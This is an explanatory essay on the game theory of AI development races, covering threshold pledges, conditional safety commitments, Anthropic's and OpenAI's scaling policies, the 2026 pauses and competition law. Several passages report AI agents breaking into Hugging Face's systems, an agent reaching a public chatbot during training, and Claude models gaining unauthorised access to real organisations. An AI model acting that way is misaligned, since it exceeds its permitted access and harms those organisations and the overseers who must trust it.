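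Suppose there are five equal developers. Each one that holds back loses 10 in competitive position but lowers the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points, which is worth 4 to every developer. A developer that holds back alone therefore loses a net 6. The table compares the results of different thresholds with a race in which nobody holds back.

| Signatures needed | Reduction in risk | Each signer's gain | Each non-signer's gain |
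|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 points | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 16 points | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 20 points | 10 | – |

With a threshold of three, the first two developers can sign without risk because nothing happens until a third signs. The third gains 2 by signing. A fourth would not sign, since it would get 6 by joining but 12 by staying out. Each developer would like to be one of the two that don't sign, so all of them may wait.

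If the pledge needs all five signatures, nobody can benefit from it without signing. Signing is never worse than refusing, but a single refusal blocks the pledge.

The number of signatures can also be misleading when one developer is much larger than the others. Suppose the large developer's restraint would lower the risk by 12 points, and restraint by each of the four small developers would lower it by only 2. If the pledge takes effect with four signatures and only the small developers sign, each gains 8 from the lower risk but loses 10 by holding back, which leaves them worse off than with no pledge. If all five hold back, each small developer has a net gain of 10.

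The pledge could require the large developer's signature, or count shares of computing power instead of companies. Either rule would give the large developer a veto. If it gives up 25 by holding back, signing leaves it 5 worse off overall, so it will refuse. The four small developers together gain 40 from the full pledge, so they could compensate it for joining.

The same approach helps in the earlier race between three equal developers, where the prize and the stake are both 1 and a developer that slowed down alone was worse off. Suppose the developers can sign a pledge to go at a speed of 0.05, down from 0.167 in the original race.

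| Who slows down | Chance of no disaster | Each signer's payoff | Non-signer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 61% | – | 0.81 |
| Two developers | 78% | 0.93 | 1.25 |
| All three | 86% | 1.15 | – |

Two developers gain by signing even if the third stays out. The third gains more and chooses a speed of 0.15, slightly slower than before. A threshold of two signers is therefore easier to reach than a threshold of three, but requiring all three is safer and removes the reward for staying out.

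Developers could also choose their own thresholds. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018), each participant says it will contribute if at least k participants do in total. It can choose k so that contributing never leaves it worse off. In the example with five equal developers, any k of three or more meets this condition.

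Reischmann and Oechssler prove that every stable outcome is efficient if participants use only such risk-free offers and keep adjusting them to do better. Some developers may still free-ride. For example, an outcome where three developers hold back and two don't is efficient, because a fourth would lose by joining. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the mechanism to offers of different amounts, which would suit developers choosing how much to slow down.

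### A pledge among researchers

In May 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a threshold pledge for researchers instead of companies. Each researcher would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier AI company signed. Those who signed could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The post suggested including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

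A website would publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies, so researchers would know when the threshold was close. It would keep the researchers' names secret until the pledge took effect, which would make signing early less risky. The proposal starts with a survey to find out whether researchers would sign any version of the pledge.

Requiring signatures from every company gives each company's staff a veto. A commenter on the post estimated that companies such as xAI were only two to five months behind the front-runner, so a one-year pause would need their researchers too. But researchers at Chinese companies might face government scrutiny, and foreign researchers in the United States could lose their visas along with their jobs.

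The post has no reliable way to check where someone works without the employer finding out. It would also let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, which is fair to them but would give others less reason to rely on their signatures.

### When voluntary commitments spread

In these examples, developers work out what serves them best. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) instead models a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever does better. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Developers earn small amounts during the race and the first to finish wins a large prize, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability p.

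Before each race, both developers say whether they are willing to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. They then race, and a developer that breaks the commitment can be punished with a loss of speed. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | Willing to commit? | With a commitment | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe, and punishes cheats | Unsafe |
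| Non-punisher | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | – | Unsafe |
| Always safe | No | – | Safe |

Ignoring the small earnings, suppose two safe developers each get 1 per round. Two unsafe developers each get 1.5 × (1 − p), so the pair does better being safe when p is above 33 percent. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one gets 3 × (1 − p), while the safe one gets nothing from the prize. Without commitments, copying favours unsafe development until p reaches about 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, unsafe behaviour therefore spreads even though developers would do better if all were safe.

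Commitments help because a punisher is safe only with a rival that has also committed, and it races against an open refuser so that the refuser gains no advantage. Ignoring any cost of making the commitment, two punishers do better than two refusers once p is above 33 percent. In the simulations, open refusers dominate at low risk, punishers in the first part of the middle range, and always-safe developers at high risk.

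Whether cheats survive depends on how much punishment slows the cheat and the developer punishing it. In the main simulations, punishment lowers a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the other developer by 0.3, it still moves at 0.7 and stays faster than the cheat. If punishing slows it by 1, it stops, and some cheats survive. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes cheats without slowing anyone else. A penalty of 0.5 only slows the cheat to the speed of a safe developer, and it reduces unsafe behaviour less in the middle range.

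Han and colleagues compare this with punishing all unsafe behaviour, whether or not the developer made a commitment. When punishment is effective and takes little from the punisher, this also suppresses risk-taking that they consider beneficial, where the chance of disaster is below 33 percent. I think that judgement is the least convincing part for advanced AI. In their model, an unsafe developer loses its own gains in a disaster, but its rival and everyone else are unharmed. If the disaster harmed them too, a 30 percent risk would be much harder to defend, and so would letting developers avoid punishment by refusing to commit.

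The model also covers only pairs of developers in a short race. Han and colleagues leave commitments among larger groups to future work.

In earlier work on the same kind of race, the group found that reciprocity, where a developer starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, can support safety in long races but not in short ones. Judging by the rules, this is because a developer that starts out safe against an unsafe rival falls half a step behind in the first round. If it then copies the rival, both move at the same speed, so it never catches up and loses the prize. This matters less in a long race, where the prize is a smaller part of what developers earn. A commitment before the race avoids the problem with rivals that openly refuse, because a developer knows from the start that they haven't signed. A rival that signs and then cheats still gets the half-step lead, so the penalty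 has to be large enough to remove that lead.

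## Can AI companies bind themselves, and have rivals followed?

The pledges in the previous examples work because nobody who signs can quietly back out. Real companies have to create that assurance themselves. Rivals must be able to see whether a company is keeping its promise, and breaking the promise must leave the company worse off than keeping it.

### When rivals see only part of what a developer does

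*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what the second player sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first. In the original two-by-two race between a careful and a fast developer, if the first mover is visibly careful, its rival is careful too and both get 3, compared with 1 each when they choose at the same time. That gain can disappear if the rival sees the first mover's choice correctly only 99 percent of the time.

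If the rival is certain that the first mover has chosen to be careful, it will dismiss any sign of speed as a false alarm and stay careful. The first mover could then switch to speed and get 4 instead of 3. A rival that thinks ahead knows this, so it can't be certain. The only equilibrium in which each developer makes a definite choice is the one they would reach without commitment, where both are fast.

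In reply, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that this result depends on ruling out random choices. If players may choose at random between actions, Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium close to the leader-follower outcome when the noise is small.

In the two-by-two race, the first mover is then careful 99 percent of the time and fast the other 1 percent. Half of all reports that the first mover is fast are false, so the rival expects to do equally well whether it responds by staying careful or by speeding up. The rival stays careful after about two thirds of these reports and speeds up after the rest, which is just enough to remove the first mover's gain from being fast. The table gives the same equilibrium for lower levels of accuracy.

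| How often the rival sees correctly | How often the first mover is careful | How often the rival stays careful after a report of speed | First mover's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 66% | 2.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 58% | 2.88 |
| 70% | 70% | 17% | 2.25 |

Below about 67 percent accuracy, this equilibrium disappears and both developers race. Racing also remains an equilibrium above that level, so greater accuracy makes the cautious outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of Bagwell's own example and found the same pattern, with a threshold of 75 percent.

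A rival's doubts about a company's intentions can have a similar effect to the company choosing its safety policy by lottery, though no company does this. As long as the rival thinks a company promising caution might be racing, the rival has a reason to take seriously any evidence that the company is moving fast.

In *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (1998), Huck and Müller tested the two predictions on economics students in Berlin. First movers could earn 4.80 by committing if the follower adapted, or 3.20 in the outcome Bagwell predicts. Each of three groups had 20 first movers, who played five rounds against changing opponents. When followers saw the choice correctly 99 percent of the time, 13 first movers committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. At 90 percent accuracy, 7 committed in the first round and 14 in the fifth. With perfect observation, 14 also committed in the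 fifth round.

With practice, players therefore moved away from Bagwell's prediction and towards the leader-follower outcome. But they learned after every round what their opponent had really done, and AI companies rarely get such quick and reliable feedback.

Later work on costly observation is similarly mixed. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends the finding that even a small cost of observing can destroy the value of commitment to ordinary price and output competition, but it also finds that the value returns if players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a contest in which the second player can pay for a more or less precise signal. The contest has an equilibrium with random choices that fully preserves the value of moving first.

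Some noise is therefore tolerable, but rivals may see very little of what an AI company does. They can watch its product launches but not the training runs that a promise to go slower would change. They may also get news late, which causes the problems described earlier for a firm that stops for good.

### What a company loses by breaking its word

A company that breaks its promise may be fined, lose customers or see its rival resume racing. The threat of a renewed race weakens during a long pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models two countries that both pause while their computing power keeps growing, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could secretly advance. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused front-runner, but after two years it would need less than six.

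Gan calculates that the agreement is worth the cost of monitoring only while the catch-up time is longer than about seven months, which in the example is true for the first 19 months. Halving that cost extends this period to almost 32 months, and doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start.

These figures are illustrative and apply to countries. Companies may have less time to respond to cheating, because their capabilities and computing power are often closer. If the follower in Gan's example has as much computing power as the front-runner, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

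Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a practical test of whether a company can control its own systems. The company should name a person with the power to stop a system, say when that power took effect, and publish numbers that others can check. It should also show that someone has used or tested the power, or admit that nobody has. They also ask whether a decision to stop would hold if competitors continued. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly answered that question in their policies.

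### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advance faster than its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures.

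The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version's broader exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

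Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said that a single company might be unable to achieve the higher levels of protection, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

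Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". He said Anthropic was responsible for that impression, although it had always been able to revise the policy.

Anthropic's argument fits the race models in which a rival uses a front-runner's restraint to catch up. But a company that simply found pausing too expensive could make the same argument, so outsiders cannot judge from it how willing Anthropic is to pause.

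In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, three promises depend on what competitors do.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
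| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that strong case | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. It roughly means AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that is dramatically accelerating AI progress.

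The first promise resembles how the front-runner behaves in the 2013 race model, where it can be only as safe as its lead allows. The second is a conditional commitment that holds only if all relevant rivals show restraint, so one careless company is enough to release Anthropic from it.

Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic does not promise to delay in such a race, although the 2013 model predicts the least safety when the leading teams are level. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, which leaves it free to be cautious but gives rivals little to rely on.

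Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. As with the mutual promises described earlier, the starting point could determine whether several companies with such policies hold back or race.

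Anthropic largely decides for itself whether its conditions are met, and it expects that it will often lack the information to be sure. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. It may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so a rival isn't guaranteed notice before a clause it relies on changes.

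Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but came to see it more positively. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about this is better than retaining a promise the company would not honor. The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

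If rivals also doubted that Anthropic would pause, dropping the promise probably changed their behaviour very little. But it did remove one deterrent to carelessness. Williams and Freund note that under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly from regulators.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under the 2025 clause mentioned earlier, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" in response to a less careful competitor. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on such a change. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

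In theory, a clause like this could restrain rivals, as the rule to partly match a rival's speed did in the earlier race between two developers.

OpenAI's clause is much weaker than that rule. The word "may" makes OpenAI's response hard to predict, and rivals have little to fear from a change that OpenAI would make only if it added little risk. The clause mainly limits how much OpenAI gives up by being careful when others are not.

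Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject internal safety recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI can also rewrite the framework, and was doing so in August 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent. The rewrite may change or remove the 2025 clause about rivals.

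Both companies also publish documents on how they comply with new laws in places such as California and the European Union. According to Anthropic, these laws require leading developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The laws make it harder to abandon safety policies altogether, but publishing a framework is a much smaller commitment than limiting the speed of AI development.

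### What other companies copied

Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top". According to Anthropic's own review, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and some companies added filters similar to Anthropic's against bioweapon misuse. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted such frameworks since 2023.

This is the best evidence that a public safety commitment can spread among rivals, but it does not show how much of the change Anthropic caused. Its competitors may have faced similar pressure from governments, customers and their own staff.

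The practices that spread were also relatively affordable. Anthropic says it introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost. It moved the more demanding security measures, such as protection against theft by states, into its recommendations for the whole industry. Its promise to copy better safeguards likewise applies only when Anthropic could adopt them as cheaply as its competitor did.

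Companies can also copy a weaker policy. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced with it.

### Matching on oversight, not on speed

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei wrote in September 2026 that the industry must improve its most advanced models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same step. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. Others in the industry replied that companies should focus on getting the engineering right rather than slow down.

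Altman responded with a matching pledge on oversight, but the exchange produced no similar promise about speed, even though that was the subject of Amodei's appeal. Giving evaluators access probably delays a company very little, so a rival can match it without risking its place in the race.

As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, outside evaluators could still make restraint easier to sustain by showing rivals what a company is doing, as long as the evaluators are free to report what they find.

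Evaluators do less to penalize companies for breaking promises. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outsiders can ask questions, give warnings or publish at most laboratories, but cannot stop anything. They propose contracts and laws that would give outsiders more power. They want companies to start by publishing who makes important decisions, because a company can do that alone without slowing down.

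In support, they examined fifty older forms of oversight and found that almost all began when one party adopted one rule without waiting for others. But examples such as the football referee are familiar because they succeeded, so we can learn little from the list about how often such a first step fails.

### Whether the pauses were replies

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed problems with its own systems. In July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* links the company's August pause to its finding that a new system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

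In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of security incidents. In one, an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to classify. The company said it made the decision independently of any security incidents. The delay came after OpenAI's pauses, which is consistent with Anthropic matching them. But the main reasons Amodei gave were security and alignment, which would justify a delay whatever OpenAI did.

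OpenAI said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its pause was evidently not a response to a rival's. Outsiders would find it difficult to establish whether its rivals slowed down in response without knowing how fast those companies had planned to go.

An accident at one company can also make others more cautious by revealing a shared danger. Several companies might then slow down at about the same time because of the accident, rather than in response to each other's restraint.

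The clearest response in 2026 was again about oversight rather than speed. OpenAI's disclosure of the breach led Anthropic to check its own evaluations for the same problem. Anthropic searched about 141,000 evaluation records, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

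### Offers to slow down together

Both companies have said they would prefer to slow down alongside others. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 essay that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). This is a version of "we hold back if you do", but the word "expect" makes it a prediction rather than a binding promise. It also depends on a way to verify that the others have slowed down or paused.

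Employees have made similar appeals. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the American government to support an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories accepted that competitive pressure prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. The petition does not commit them to stop work if governments fail to act.

OpenAI made a more detailed proposal in December. It wants shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and companies could adjust these limits as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI also said it would rather give up building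 superintelligence than risk humanity losing control of its future, and called on other leading laboratories to adopt the same principle.

The proposal came hours after Amodei presented ideas for laws on the pace of AI development. By then both companies were asking for common rules, but OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits it proposed or what role governments would play.

OpenAI's suggested measure would also be hard for rivals to check. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts how a text continues. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published results for its own models, but they come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

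### What competition law allows

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that a company may pause on its own, because a violation requires an agreement. If several competitors formally agree to pause, a court could treat this as a plan to limit output. Such plans are normally illegal "per se", meaning the court does not consider the reasons for them.

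Safety might not be an adequate defence even if a court did consider the reasons. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that prevented a catastrophe, but companies would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

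He considers a design by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett easier to defend. Each laboratory would sign a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor would test models for dangerous capabilities and trigger pauses. The legal risk would remain, because one company's failed test would still restrict what another could develop. The commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement between the companies.

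Under American law, a company therefore takes the least legal risk when it restrains itself unconditionally, though rivals may offset that restraint. It takes the most when it exchanges promises with rivals, though those promises could give each company a reason to hold back. A public offer by one company to pause if others do might fall in between. If its rivals publicly accepted and then paused, a court might infer an agreement from their statements and actions. Giving outside evaluators access does not itself limit output, which may be another reason companies found it easier to match each other on oversight than on speed.

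The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead suggests that new guidelines could explain when a safety pause should be assessed more fully instead of being condemned automatically. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at specified capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. In June 2026, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass such a law.
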